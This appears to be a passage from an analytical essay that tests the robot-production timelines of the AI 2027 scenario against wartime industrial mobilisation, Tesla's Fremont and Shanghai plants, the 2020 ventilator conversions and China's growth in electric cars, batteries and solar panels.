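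Machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, ran short first. According to Field, they were almost the only thing the government rationed in December 1941. Every new weapons plant needed them at the start, and toolmakers could not expand without more of them, so a shortage in this small industry delayed large ones.

In 1942 the shortages spread, and manufacturers began to hoard materials and stop and start production lines as supplies came and went. At first officials gave urgent orders priority ratings, which told suppliers whose order to fill first, but they issued so many high ratings that the system became much less useful. Late that year the War Production Board, the agency in charge of industrial mobilisation, announced the Controlled Materials Plan. The board gave the army, the navy and other large buyers fixed amounts of steel, copper and aluminium, and each buyer divided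 its share among its contractors. This worked better because buyers could not promise more metal than was available, but the plan did not come fully into force until the middle of 1943. A superintelligent planner could presumably have designed the scheme in an afternoon and avoided much of the waste, but it would still have had to choose between ships, tanks and new factories.

Replacing natural rubber required a whole new industry. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of the United States' natural rubber imports, and the country had effectively no source of its own. The shortage hurt both productivity and military capability, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. The government spent heavily on synthetic rubber, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it still took four years to build the industry from almost nothing. Annual production doubled every five or six months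 over that time, so even very fast growth can involve a long wait when it starts from close to zero.

### Did the factories get better at it?

Economists disagree about whether the war made manufacturers more efficient. The usual measure is total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that productivity in American manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, and by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. He attributes the fall to firms having to switch suddenly to products they had never made, during constant shortages. Firms did learn to make those products more cheaply, but most of what they learned was of little use after the war, when they stopped making them.

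The wartime figures are uncertain because munitions had no market price. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24, which reflects well on bomber makers only if it was also three times as useful. Otherwise, they were simply charging more. Field trusts the comparison of 1941 with 1948 more, since both were in effect peacetime years. He acknowledges that the economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical.

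Ilzetzki reached a more optimistic result by following individual aircraft plants month by month. His records cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and give the worker-hours that went into the last plane of each month. Comparing busy plants with quiet ones would mislead, because the government gave more orders to plants that were already efficient. He therefore used changes in national demand for broad types of aircraft, which depended mostly on the course of the war. For example, when commanders found that bombers needed fighter escorts, demand for fighters rose however efficient any particular fighter plant was.

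Ilzetzki found that when demand for a plant's aircraft rose by 1%, output per worker-hour rose by about a third of a percent within a year. The gains were about 60% larger at plants that had been using their buildings and machines most intensively at the start of the war than at less busy plants. He calls this "learning by necessity". Managers moved from custom work to assembly lines, subcontracted work and tried to reduce absenteeism. Across the industry, monthly aircraft output grew about 3.5-fold from January 1942, while hours worked and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold.

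The two findings mostly fit together. Ilzetzki measures how quickly a plant improves while it keeps making the same model, whereas Field's measure includes the cost of switching products. Field gives the example of a factory that stops making B-24s, replaces its specialised tools and starts on B-29s. Costs fall during each production run but jump at the changeover, so a study of the runs alone would find steady improvement.

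This is a problem for the successive generations of robots in AI 2027. If each better robot needs new tooling, every changeover will disrupt production and lose some of the skill gained in making the previous model. A planner could reduce these losses by freezing the design for a while, as the army did when it bought standard aircraft and sent them to separate centres for modification, but this would sacrifice some of the improvement that the scenario depends on.

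Ilzetzki's result also limits how much growth can come from better methods alone. If his estimate held for large changes, a doubling of demand would raise output per hour by about 26%, and the rest of the increase would have to come from more hours. He studied human managers, and a superintelligence might find larger improvements. The plants that improved most were already under strain, which suggests that methods could be improved even where machines had no spare capacity.

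### What carries over to robots

Wartime factories mostly copied products that already worked. Consolidated had delivered B-24s before Ford built any, and Grumman was flying its planes before General Motors made them. No humanoid robot can yet replace a factory worker through a year of shifts. The B-29, which was a new design, may therefore be a better comparison than the B-24, though its engineers had spent decades learning how aircraft fail. If superintelligence could produce a durable robot design in weeks, it would remove the largest difference between wartime conversion and a robot buildup.

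The supply of unemployed workers also helped. The United States had 8.1 million unemployed people in 1940 and 670,000 in 1944, and manufacturing employment grew by more than 6 million between 1939 and 1944. In AI 2027, the new workers are people who have lost their jobs to AI. This is plausible for simple assembly but less so for toolmaking and electrical work, which take years to learn. Constant expert instruction might shorten the training.

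Floor space looks like a smaller obstacle. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory. American aircraft makers added more than 150 million square feet by 1943, so a million humanoids a month would need less floor space than that one industry added. Todd's billion a year would need about seventy times as much as the aircraft makers added, unless manufacturers used the space much more intensively.

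Demand for robots could be larger than wartime demand for weapons. A machine that does most manual work would be worth buying in almost every industry and country, and demand wouldn't fall off as it does for weapons when a war ends. Money would be less of a limit than in any of Denain and Rivière's six cases. But private buyers can't ban car production or ration copper, as American officials did during the war. A government racing China might impose similar controls to speed up robot production. Without such controls, robot makers would have to outbid everyone else for materials and workers, which usually takes longer.

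The war offers much less support for the later part of the scenario, in which the zones' total output doubles in a year or less. The share of American output that went to war rose from under 2% in 1939 to 40% in 1944, so tank and plane production grew largely by displacing other production. Total industrial production only doubled between 1939 and 1945, and it started from a depressed level. It grew 45% between 1941 and 1944, not much more than the 38% it grew in peacetime between 1921 and 1924. Even these figures may be too high, because Field points out that the Federal Reserve's index relied heavily on optimistic guesses about productivity. At the wartime rate of about 15% a year, total industrial output doubles every five years. A planner who wanted more robots could get the first tens of millions by taking factories, metal and workers from other uses, as Roosevelt's officials did for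 tanks, but there would be nothing left to take long before the robot economy was as large as the human one.

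## How quickly can a car or electronics plant be turned over to robots?

Even with a finished design, General Motors took most of a year to get its car plants making navy planes in volume. Refitting a plant today takes about as long. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully retooling an American car assembly plant takes six to ten months. That counts only the time until the plant restarts, when it may be making just a few units a day. The million robots a month in AI 2027 is a full production rate, and reaching that rate after the first unit can take longer than the refit.

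Converting a plant takes roughly five steps. Workers clear out the old line. Engineers order and install new equipment, much of it custom-built. The makers of each part then have to show that parts made with their production tools match the drawings. The plant builds trial batches, and when something doesn't fit, engineers change a tool or a part and check it again. Finally, managers raise the line's speed over months, and at each new speed they find another station that can't keep up.

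Some of these steps can overlap. A company can order machines while the old line is still running, but it can't install them in the space that line occupies. It also can't finish the tools for a part that designers are still changing.

### Tesla's conversion at Fremont

Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, is the clearest current case of a car line being converted to build humanoid robots. Tesla used to build its two most expensive cars there, the Model S and Model X. Times in the table are measured from the day the last of those cars left the line. The dates before July come mainly from 24tv.ua's *Tesla разобрала свой автозавод во Фремонте* (2026).

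| Date | Months after the last car | What happened, or what Tesla plans |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | −3 | Musk announces the end of both models |
| Early April 2026 | −1 | Tesla stops taking custom orders |
| Early May 2026 | 0 | The last cars leave the line |
| July 10, 2026 | 2 | Tesla shows the old line cleared |
| August 2026 | 3 | Several hundred robots a week, by press reports |
| October 21, 2026 | 5½ | Tesla announces its first "production-quality" robots |
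| End of 2026 | 8 | Target of more than 1,000 a week |
| October 2027 at the earliest | 17 or more | Full rate of about 20,000 a week |

Clearing the line took 46 days, according to Dnistran's *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory*. Heavy machines broke up concrete channels in the floor, and crews removed the conveyors and robot arms before preparing the floor for the new line (*Tesla zlikwidowała linię Modelu S i X*, 2026). The new equipment included production lines bought from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for batteries and actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move a robot's joints, according to *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社. The same article put the whole refit at about four months, but it was published on July 2, two months after the last car was built, so that figure was probably a planned duration.

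By October 21, five and a half months after the last car, Tesla had most of the line in place. That is slightly less than the shortest time in Denain and Rivière's range. Tesla had advantages that another company might lack. It chose when the old line stopped, almost certainly ordered much of the equipment before then, and was already running a pilot line for Optimus in the same factory.

Reaching the full production rate looks much slower, and Musk estimates it will take at least another year. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla is still trying out different designs for production. *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tesla's quarterly update calls the line an "Early Ramp" and leaves its annual capacity blank.

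The robots' hands make production hard to speed up. Each robot's hands and forearms contain more than 100 small parts and screws that workers still fit by hand, according to Infobae's *Tesla ya fabrica cientos de Optimus a la semana* (2026), which relays The Information's reporting. Some robots come out misaligned, and workers have to take them off the line and redo them. The touch sensors also fail, so Tesla has designed a replaceable glove containing them to avoid changing the whole hand. KultureGeek's *Tesla produit des centaines de robots Optimus par semaine* adds that Tesla hasn't said how many of the several hundred robots a week were finished and how many needed immediate rework. The number of usable robots may therefore be lower than the headline rate.

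At Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, Musk said he expected the company to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He didn't say the line would reach a million robots a year by then. He also said that scaling up production is far harder than designing the robot, because almost every component is new. Tesla has often missed its target dates, so 17 months from the last car to full-rate robot production is best read as a minimum.

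Most of that time is needed because the product is unfinished. If Tesla had started with a durable robot and a settled design, it could have bought the final tools at the start, and the climb to full output might have been months shorter. AI 2027 assumes something like this, since Agent-5 designs the robots. But the plants would still need refitting. To make a million robots a month, twelve lines of Fremont's planned size would all have to reach full rate within thirteen months of Agent-5's first use. If each refit took five or six months, as at Fremont, and began on the first day, about seven months would be left for trial batches and the climb to full output.

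### What a car plant has that a robot plant needs

A car plant usually has four main shops. The first stamps sheet steel into panels, the second welds the panels into a body, and the third paints it. The fourth is final assembly, where workers fit the seats, wiring, wheels, motor and remaining parts. A humanoid robot has no large steel body, so the stamping presses, most of the welding line and nearly all of the paint shop are useless to a robot maker. These are among the most expensive equipment in the plant.

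The building, its power supply, the loading docks, the space for testing finished machines, and the people who know how to run an assembly line all carry over. Tesla moved workers and engineers from the Model S and Model X to Optimus and added some from the Model Y, according to KultureGeek. Final assembly carries over more as a skill than as equipment. At Fremont, Tesla had to remove even the conveyors and the channels in the floor.

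Converting an old plant still saves a lot of time in the West, where Denain and Rivière say a new plant takes two years or more. They see little advantage in conversion in China, where builders can finish a new plant in six to nine months at best.

Electronics plants already have lines that assemble circuit boards, workers who fit tiny screws all day, and equipment for testing every unit. The big phone assemblers also change much of their tooling every year for new models. But electronics plants lack experience with heavy moving parts and buy most of their components. They may be a better starting point than car plants for building a robot with delicate hands, though a plant that makes car gearboxes or motors may be better suited than either to making the robot's joints.

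### Todd's calculation from the weight of cars

Todd estimates that converted car plants could make a billion humanoid robots a year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kg in total at 1,500 kg each. If car makers could turn that capacity into humanoids weighing about 80 kg at 50% efficiency, they would make about 840 million a year, or about nine for each car given up. Todd rounds the total up to a billion.

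One objection is that weight is a poor measure of the work involved. Much of a car's weight is in large, simple pieces, and a press can stamp a door panel in seconds. A humanoid has far more precision parts per kilogram. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical one, so the nine robots that replace one car would need 180 to 360, plus the accompanying motors and sensors. An electric car may need only one or two drive motors. Todd doubles his estimate of the robot's cost to allow for fine motor control, but in the output estimate the only allowance for this is the 50%, which also has to cover everything else.

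A reader of Todd's essay argued in reply that the factory is rarely what limits output. Car plants depend on layers of suppliers, and when one supplier stops, the plant stops. The reader also argued that manufacturers still build machines as precise as these robots by hand, that each robot would need long whole-body calibration, and that moving from the laboratory to the factory would take 20 years.

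The claims about precision have not held up well. The reader assumed a robot with 240 separate joint movements, several times more than most current humanoids have, and AgiBot alone had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. The point about suppliers has held up much better, since converting an assembly plant doesn't convert the plants that supply it. Tesla's suppliers couldn't keep up even at several hundred robots a week, according to Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). Tesla has the same problem with cars after more than a decade of mass production. In October the company said in a shareholder update, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that battery supply still limits how fast it can increase car output worldwide.

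People also still want cars, which would limit how many car plants switch to robots, but the scenario doesn't need all of them. Tesla kept its Model 3 and Model Y lines at Fremont and gave up only the two models that sold poorly, as any private company would. If every car maker did the same, robot makers would get the least busy plants first.

The number needed depends on how many robots can replace one car, and estimates of that differ by about a factor of ten. Denain and Rivière think a humanoid plant would make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, against 0.1 cars per square foot in a car plant, or a little under one robot per car. Tesla's target implies ten robots per car, since the million-robot line replaces one that Tesla's shareholder reports listed at 100,000 cars a year. The last column of the table applies each ratio to all 90 million cars.

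| Basis | Robots per car given up | Humanoids a year if every car plant converted |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, from weight | 9.4 | 840 million |
| Tesla's target for Fremont | 10 | 900 million |
| Denain and Rivière, from floor space | 0.9 | about 80 million |

Tesla's target closely matches Todd's ratio, but so far it is only a target. Several hundred robots a week is roughly 15,000 to 25,000 a year, or about one robot for every five cars the old line could make. If Fremont settles near 100,000 robots a year, Denain and Rivière's ratio will look right, and converted plants will look unable to make a billion a year. If it gets close to a million, that will be the first real evidence for Todd's calculation.

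Making AI 2027's 12 million robots a year would take about a seventh of the world's car plants at the lower ratio and about a seventieth at the higher one. Many car plants, especially in China, already run well below capacity, so reaching that figure doesn't require making fewer cars, though making a billion robots a year would.

### Floor space and workers for 10 million humanoids

Denain and Rivière's figure of 0.09 robots per square foot comes from Agility's 70,000-square-foot RoboFab, which they assume could make 6,000 robots a year. Dividing 10 million robots by that figure gives their 110 million square feet. They compare this to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, which works out to 5.5 million square feet each. Tesla says that plant has more than 10 million square feet of floor space, so eleven might be enough.

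The density is an informed guess, since RoboFab has never come near 6,000 robots a year. Car plants have a similar density, and Denain and Rivière found about the same figure for a factory that makes four-legged robots. The estimate could easily be too low, because a humanoid takes up much less room on a line than a car. Tesla's plan assumes a higher density. At 0.09 robots per square foot, a million a year would need 11 million square feet, about twice the floor space of the entire Fremont factory, where Tesla is also still building two kinds of car.

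Their estimate of the workers needed looks too low. They assume 2,000 people to build each of the 20 plants, or 40,000 in all, and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them afterwards, which is at most 6,000 per plant. Tesla's large car plants have each employed around 20,000, which would mean about 400,000 people for 20 plants. At the ratio RoboFab planned, 500 staff in 70,000 square feet, the plants would need almost 800,000, although a large plant should need fewer people per robot than a small one.

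Even 800,000 people is far fewer than the 6 million that American manufacturing added during the war. Denain and Rivière point out that most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train people during the year or so it takes to get a plant ready. Engineers who install and adjust production lines would be harder to find, since twenty plants opening together would all need them in the same few months.

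### Ford, ventilators and Foxconn

Denain and Rivière's main example of a fast refit is Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky. They write that Ford converted its 3 million square feet from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. That must have been the planned length of the shutdown, because Ford made the petrol Escape there until December 2025, their study came out in April 2026, and the new electric pickup was planned for 2027. The figure is useful as an experienced car maker's estimate of the time needed to switch from one vehicle to another. It provides little evidence about switching to a new kind of machine, and none yet about how fast output rises afterwards.

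The ventilator conversions of 2020 were far quicker. On March 20, as hospitals feared running out of ventilators for Covid patients, General Motors announced that it would work with Ventec, a small ventilator maker in Washington State. They chose a General Motors plant in Kokomo, Indiana, that made electronic parts for cars. The first ventilators reached hospitals in mid-April, about four weeks after the announcement. By the start of September the two companies had delivered all 30,000 that the American government had ordered. That was an average of more than 6,000 a month, while Ventec had previously made a couple of hundred a month of the same design.

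Kokomo shows how fast a conversion can go when nearly everything is in its favour. Ventec's ventilator already worked and was familiar to regulators. It had several hundred parts, compared with Optimus's 10,000, and workers could assemble it by hand at benches, so the plant didn't have to wait for much new machinery. Ford and GE Healthcare took the same approach, licensing a simple air-driven ventilator from Airon, a Florida company that had been making about three a day. A superintelligence that wanted robots quickly could do the same by designing one that people can assemble by hand from parts already on the market. The robot would be somewhat lower in quality and take more labour to build, but labour is what AI 2027's zones have most of at the start.

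The comparison is weaker on volume. The total of 30,000 ventilators is less than two days of the scenario's robot production, and General Motors could get enough parts for them from its existing suppliers. To supply parts for millions of robots, the suppliers would have to build new production lines.

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, has tried to make robots on a huge scale. In 2011 its chairman, Terry Gou, said it would have a million robots in its factories within three years. The robots were mostly arms, and Foxconn built many of them itself. By 2016 it had installed about 40,000 and could make around 10,000 a year, though it still bought the motors and reducers from other firms. Foxconn had the money and the factories, and it could have used huge numbers of robots itself. But arms at the time were poor at the delicate work of assembling phones, and people remained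 cheaper for most of it. Foxconn therefore probably fell short more because the robots could do too little than because it couldn't build them fast enough.

Electronics contractors are now trying again with humanoids. Foxconn said in 2025 that it planned to use them on the lines in Houston that build servers for the chip designer Nvidia. The same year, Jabil, an American contract manufacturer, agreed to produce the Apollo humanoid for the start-up Apptronik and to test it in its own plants. If the robots prove useful there, the contractors will both make them and be their first customers, and they could start with the floor space and workers they already have.

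## Do China's industrial scale-ups show what is possible?

China's growth in cars, batteries and solar panels is the best recent example of fast physical expansion. Chinese firms can often finish a new plant within a year, so they have little reason to convert old ones. Because ordinary managers achieved this growth in peacetime, optimists treat it as the least that a superintelligence could do. Sceptics reply that even China's best years were much slower than AI 2027 requires, and that the United States could not copy them.

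### Tesla's Shanghai plant

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is the usual example of Chinese building speed. Denain and Rivière think it is one of the better guides to building robots, because assembling a car is more like assembling a humanoid than most factory work is. They count eight months from groundbreaking to trial cars. The later dates in the table come from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory marks 3m vehicle production milestone* (2024) and *Tesla's Shanghai plant powers 52% of automaker's global 2025 deliveries* (2026).

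| Date | Months after groundbreaking | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 0 | Tesla breaks ground |
| Autumn 2019 | 8 | Trial cars |
| December 30, 2019 | 12 | First deliveries |
| August 2022 | 43 | One millionth car |
| September 2023 | 56 | Two millionth |
| October 2024 | 69 | Three millionth |
| December 2025 | 83 | Four millionth |

The eight months leave out the time Tesla spent getting the land and designing the plant. Crews were already preparing the site in December 2018, according to The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai Revealed*. The plant made the Model 3, which Tesla already built in California. At first workers only did final assembly, using parts shipped from the United States, according to iiab.live's *Gigafactory Shanghai*, a copy of an old Wikipedia article. Even so, Tesla later repeated this speed with a smaller plant for large storage batteries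 in the same district, which took nine months from groundbreaking to operation, according to the city's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025).

Tesla's Shanghai factory took much longer to reach full output than to build. It made its first million cars at an average of about 32,000 a month and its second million at about 77,000. After that the rate stopped rising, and shipments fell in both 2024 and 2025, according to Electrek. A robot plant on the same schedule would deliver its first robots around when it would need to be at full output in the AI 2027 scenario.

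Money would be a smaller problem. At Denain and Rivière's figure of 0.09 robots per square foot, making 12 million robots a year would take about 30 plants the size of Tesla's in Shanghai. China Daily's *Tesla's $7b Shanghai plant begins trial production* put the total planned investment in that plant at $7.25 billion, so 30 would cost a little over $200 billion, compared with the trillions Wall Street invests in the scenario.

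### Electric cars, batteries and solar panels

The fast scenarios need a whole industry, including its suppliers, to grow at once. BYD, a Chinese company that makes both electric cars and their batteries, is the most striking case. 42HOW's *By the Numbers* (2023) gives its output for 2020; BYD's own stock-exchange notice, *Production and Sales Volume for December 2022*, gives 2021 and 2022; and *2024 (Full Year) Global*, a compilation of company figures, gives 2023. The national figures in the table cover only the boom years of 2022 and 2023.

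| Product | Years | Growth in yearly production | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYD, vehicles of all kinds | 2020 to 2023 | 420,000 to 3.05 million, about 7 times | 13 months |
| BYD, electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles only | 2021 to 2022 | 607,000 to 1.88 million, 3.1 times | 7 months |
| All Chinese makers, electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles | 2021 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 16 months |
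| Chinese solar panels | 2021 to 2023 | 182 to 499 gigawatts, 2.7 times | 16 months |

In 2022, BYD's fastest year of growth, its sales of electric and plug-in vehicles rose 209% but its total vehicle sales rose only 152%, according to Gasgoo's *BYD scores 152.46% YoY surge in 2022 auto sales* (2023). The total rose less because the company was dropping petrol cars at the same time. Growth in production then slowed to 62% in 2023, 41% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Growth in American aircraft output slowed in much the same way during the Second World War.

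American factories slowed because they ran short of workers and materials, while BYD slowed because it ran short of buyers. BYD's total monthly sales were lower than a year earlier in each of the last four months of 2025, according to CarNewsChina's *BYD sold 4.6 million cars in 2025* (2026). Its growth in the later years therefore understates how fast it could have grown with unlimited demand, but its growth in 2022 probably doesn't. 42HOW estimates that BYD used about 94% of its capacity that year, up from 70% in 2020. 42HOW's capacity figure is too low for the number of cars BYD made, but the plants were close to full either way.

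The evidence for batteries is less direct. BYD's cells made up 69.1 gigawatt-hours, or 23.45%, of the car batteries installed in China in 2022, according to *Top stories of BYD in 2022* (Monika, 2023). That implies a national total of about 295 gigawatt-hours, or 42 kilowatt-hours for each of the 7.06 million electric and plug-in vehicles that MarkLines' *China maintains global leadership in NEV production and sales volumes* gives for that year. Production of these vehicles rose 102% in 2022 (CnEVPost, 2024) and 36% in 2023 (China Daily, *China's car production, sales hit a record high*). Unless the average battery changed size a great deal, battery supply must have grown at a similar pace, doubling about every 16 months.

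Solar power gives the best evidence that all the stages of a supply chain can grow together. Factories turn purified silicon into thin wafers, wafers into cells, and cells into panels. In 2022 Chinese output of silicon rose 63%, wafers 58% and panels 59%, according to Global Times. In 2023 wafers rose 68%, cells 65% and panels 69%, according to TaiyangNews' *China's solar PV output in 2023 exceeded RMB 1.7 trillion* (2024). No stage held the others back for long. This matters for robots because sceptics expect the scarcest part to limit production. However, the solar chain has only a few main stages, while a humanoid has thousands of different parts.

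### Why Chinese firms build so fast

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months to build. For robots they use six to nine months, assuming huge demand and unlimited money. Much of China's lead over the West comes from location. Part makers, assemblers and customers are in the same industrial districts, so an engineer who finds a faulty part can visit the supplier that afternoon. Denain and Rivière think this is why Chinese reducer makers improve their products much faster than their Japanese rivals, whose suppliers and customers are spread out.

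Local governments compete to attract factories and help pay for them. Tesla was the only bidder for its land in Shanghai. Beijing's E-Town technology zone offers robot firms free workspace, sales subsidies and vouchers for buying data, according to a Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). BYD received about 10.4 billion yuan in electric vehicle subsidies in 2022, according to Gasgoo's *BYD scores 96.2% YoY spike in 2022 annual revenue* (2023). That was around 5,600 yuan, or $800, for each electric or plug-in vehicle it sold, and equal to almost two-thirds of its net profit.

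Chinese builders also often work around the clock. Going from one shift to three can cut the labour-limited steps to a third of their length at most, and it doesn't shorten the wait for concrete to set or machines to arrive. Because China builds factories constantly, a company starting a plant there can hire construction crews and line engineers who have just finished one. A superintelligence could instruct workers who lack that experience, in any country.

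Firms and officials also put up with waste that Western investors would probably refuse to fund. At the end of 2023 the world's solar factories, 83% of them in China by capacity, could make 1,103 gigawatts of panels a year, but they made only 612, according to EnergyTrend's *China's photovoltaic module production exceeds 500GW in 2023* (2024). Bernreuter Research's *China saves its solar industry with installation record of 260 GW* estimates that the world installed only about 450 gigawatts that year. Capacity had grown by more than 60% in twelve months. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Reuters that China deliberately floods a market with subsidies and competitors to speed up learning. Prices then stay so low for years that almost no firm makes a profit, and the few that survive are very strong.

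A superintelligent planner with government backing might reproduce much of this. It could open factories before it had orders and accept losses for years. The supplier districts, which grew up over decades, would be harder to reproduce.

### What the fast years rested on

BYD launched its first plug-in hybrid in 2008 and started making an electric car in 2009, according to ABI Research's *BYD vehicle sales*. It therefore had more than ten years to learn how to make these cars before its output rose sharply in 2021 and 2022. It began that boom with idle capacity for about 180,000 cars a year and invested over 100 billion yuan in fixed assets during those two years.

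Solar firms had an even simpler task. By 2023 two standard wafer sizes made up 98% of the market, according to TaiyangNews, so a company could open a new plant by buying much the same machines as its competitors. None of these industries had to invent its product while expanding. Tesla's experience at Fremont, where engineers are still changing the robot's hands, suggests how much doing so slows a scale-up.

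Humanoids are at a much earlier stage. Reuters points out that China began its fastest growth in cars and solar panels once those industries were mature, whereas humanoids still have unresolved problems with dexterity, reliability, intelligence and cost. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese company that makes AI for robots, complained in March that "a lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working." At a state-funded training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, a new trainer gets about one usable movement from 300 attempts.

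Superintelligence would probably help most with this problem. Gao Yang, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, described the robot's brain as the weakest link in an interview for *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026). If he is right, China has already built much of what a robot boom would need but still needs better software. A superintelligence would also have to show that the robots' bodies are durable.

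### China's plans for humanoids

China's government is treating humanoids much as it treated electric cars. National, provincial and local governments bought at least $230 million of humanoids and related equipment in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier, according to Reuters's review of nearly 1,000 public tenders. That is about three-quarters of the revenue of AgiBot, the largest maker, over the same period. State Grid, the national power company, plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs. Chinese firms working on AI for robots also raised 93.5 billion yuan ($13 billion) from private investors in those six months, nearly twice the planned cost of Tesla's Shanghai plant, although much of that is going to software.

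Official and industry bodies in China report far more robots than Western analysts do. Counterpoint counted 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports one Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives another industry group's figure of more than 40,000. An official at the industry ministry said in July that China expected to build more than 100,000 in 2026. For Counterpoint's count to reach 100,000, makers would have to ship 62,000 in the fourth quarter, almost four times as many as in the third. The ministry is probably counting more kinds of robot, or including unsold ones.

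The size of the robots matters as well as their number. Morgan Stanley analyst Sheng Zhong expects half-size humanoids, such as Unitree's G1, to make up about 70% of shipments this year, according to The Business Times' *‘How many will survive?’* (2026). The plants that make them may not be ready to build full-size ones.

In May the components supplier Lingyi iTech started production at a robot plant in E-Town, four months after planning began, its vice-president told reporters. That is quicker than Tesla's refit at Fremont and half the time Tesla took in Shanghai. Lingyi's first-phase target is only 10,000 robots a year, and it hasn't explained how much of the building already existed. It aims to make 500,000 a year by 2030, which would mean doubling yearly output about every eight months for roughly four years. BYD grew at close to that pace in its best year.

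Parts makers from other industries are moving into robotics. Leili, which once got nearly 90% of its revenue from motors for home appliances, now makes small motors for robot hands, according to Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026). Each hand can need 15 or 16 of them. Robot parts brought in less than 1% of Leili's sales in the first half of 2026, though the amount had more than doubled in a year. The company's earlier move into car motors is a guide to how fast such changes happen without a boom. Its revenue from car motors rose from about 100 million yuan in 2017 to 940 million in 2025, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

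### Warnings of a glut

Beijing is worried that firms are building too much too soon. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them similar models, before the technology had matured. It repeated the warning on August 28, 2026, urging robot firms to avoid "blind expansion", according to Yicai Global's *China's Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026). On October 9 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council told local governments not to copy each other's investments or inflate bubbles, according to Xataka's *China lleva años apostando por la IA y los humanoides* (2026). Their guidelines covered new industries in general and kept humanoids among the technologies Beijing wants to spread.

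At least 29 Chinese robot companies have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since the start of 2025, according to World Journal's *中國機器人產業洗牌 近兩年約30家企業退場* (2026). The automation that one of them, Yinghe, installed at a lighting factory didn't meet the agreed standard, and a court ordered the company to remove the equipment and pay back 26.9 million yuan. The head of the research firm Gaogong expects the humanoid industry's first major reorganisation in 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027* (2026).

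A glut is bad for investors, but it would help a sudden robot boom. In 1940 and 1941 the American government and its allies paid for factories that built most of their planes later. China's spare robot plants could help in the same way if useful software arrived, since owners could increase production without waiting for new buildings. But the spare capacity is still small. Even if China really can build 100,000 humanoids this year, that is less than 1% of the 12 million robots a year in AI 2027. The plants would also need new tooling if a superintelligence designed a different robot. A shakeout in 2027 might close some of them just before they became useful, though a buyer with enough money could buy the plants cheaply and rehire the engineers.

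### How close China's record comes to the scenario

AI 2027's target is about six doublings above the 200,000 humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027, and the scenario allows thirteen months to reach it. Those doublings would take a little over six years at the pace of BYD's best three years, and about eight at the pace of the solar boom. They would take about three and a half years if robot makers could sustain the pace of BYD's best single year, which BYD itself couldn't.

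To meet the schedule, superintelligence would have to make the scale-up three to six times faster than BYD's. The fivefold speed-up over wartime conversion that Kokotajlo and colleagues assume falls within that range. China's record doesn't rule out a million robots a month by the end of 2028, but it isn't evidence that such a speed-up is possible, because nobody has seen one that large.

Doubling times may also make scaling up robot production look harder than it is, since the robot industry is tiny beside the industries that could supply it. BYD added about 1.2 million vehicles to its yearly output in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024. If a plant can make ten robots in place of one car, as Tesla plans at Fremont, the capacity BYD added in one of those years could make about 12 million robots a year. On Denain and Rivière's estimate of a little under one robot per car, it could make about a million.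 Even the 3.4 million electric and plug-in vehicles that all Chinese makers added to their yearly output in 2022 would correspond to only about 3 million robots. The optimists' case from China therefore depends heavily on how many robots a plant can make in place of one car.

The sceptics' second point, that the United States can't copy China, is stronger. Tesla reportedly built its Shanghai factory for 65% less than its Model 3 factory in the United States. Much of the saving came from local suppliers, officials and builders, whom Tesla can't bring home. The United States could relax its rules inside a special zone, but it would still have to find the toolmakers and motor makers. It can no longer easily import finished robots instead, because the Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoids in July 2026.

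This affects who owns the world's robots more than how many there are. In AI 2027, the US and Chinese governments both set up special economic zones, and the Chinese ones could supply most of the million robots made each month. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, a group that studies how advanced AI could change society, discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in the industrial explosion. This is Forethought's term for accelerating growth in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. Such a state might build industry fastest even if it lost the race to build the best AI.

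An American buildout would probably have to start with converted car plants and whatever parts it could buy abroad. Many of those parts, and most of the rare earths used in motor magnets, come from China. In the scenario, each government fears the other's weapons, so that trade might not last long.

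## Which parts and materials would run short first?

Reducers, the gear units in a robot's joints, would probably run short first. If the million robots a month in AI 2027 were all humanoids, makers would need about 24 times the world's present output of the scarcest types of reducer. Force sensors and precision screws would run short next. Magnets could run short at almost any production volume if China stopped exporting them.

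### Why one missing part stops the whole robot

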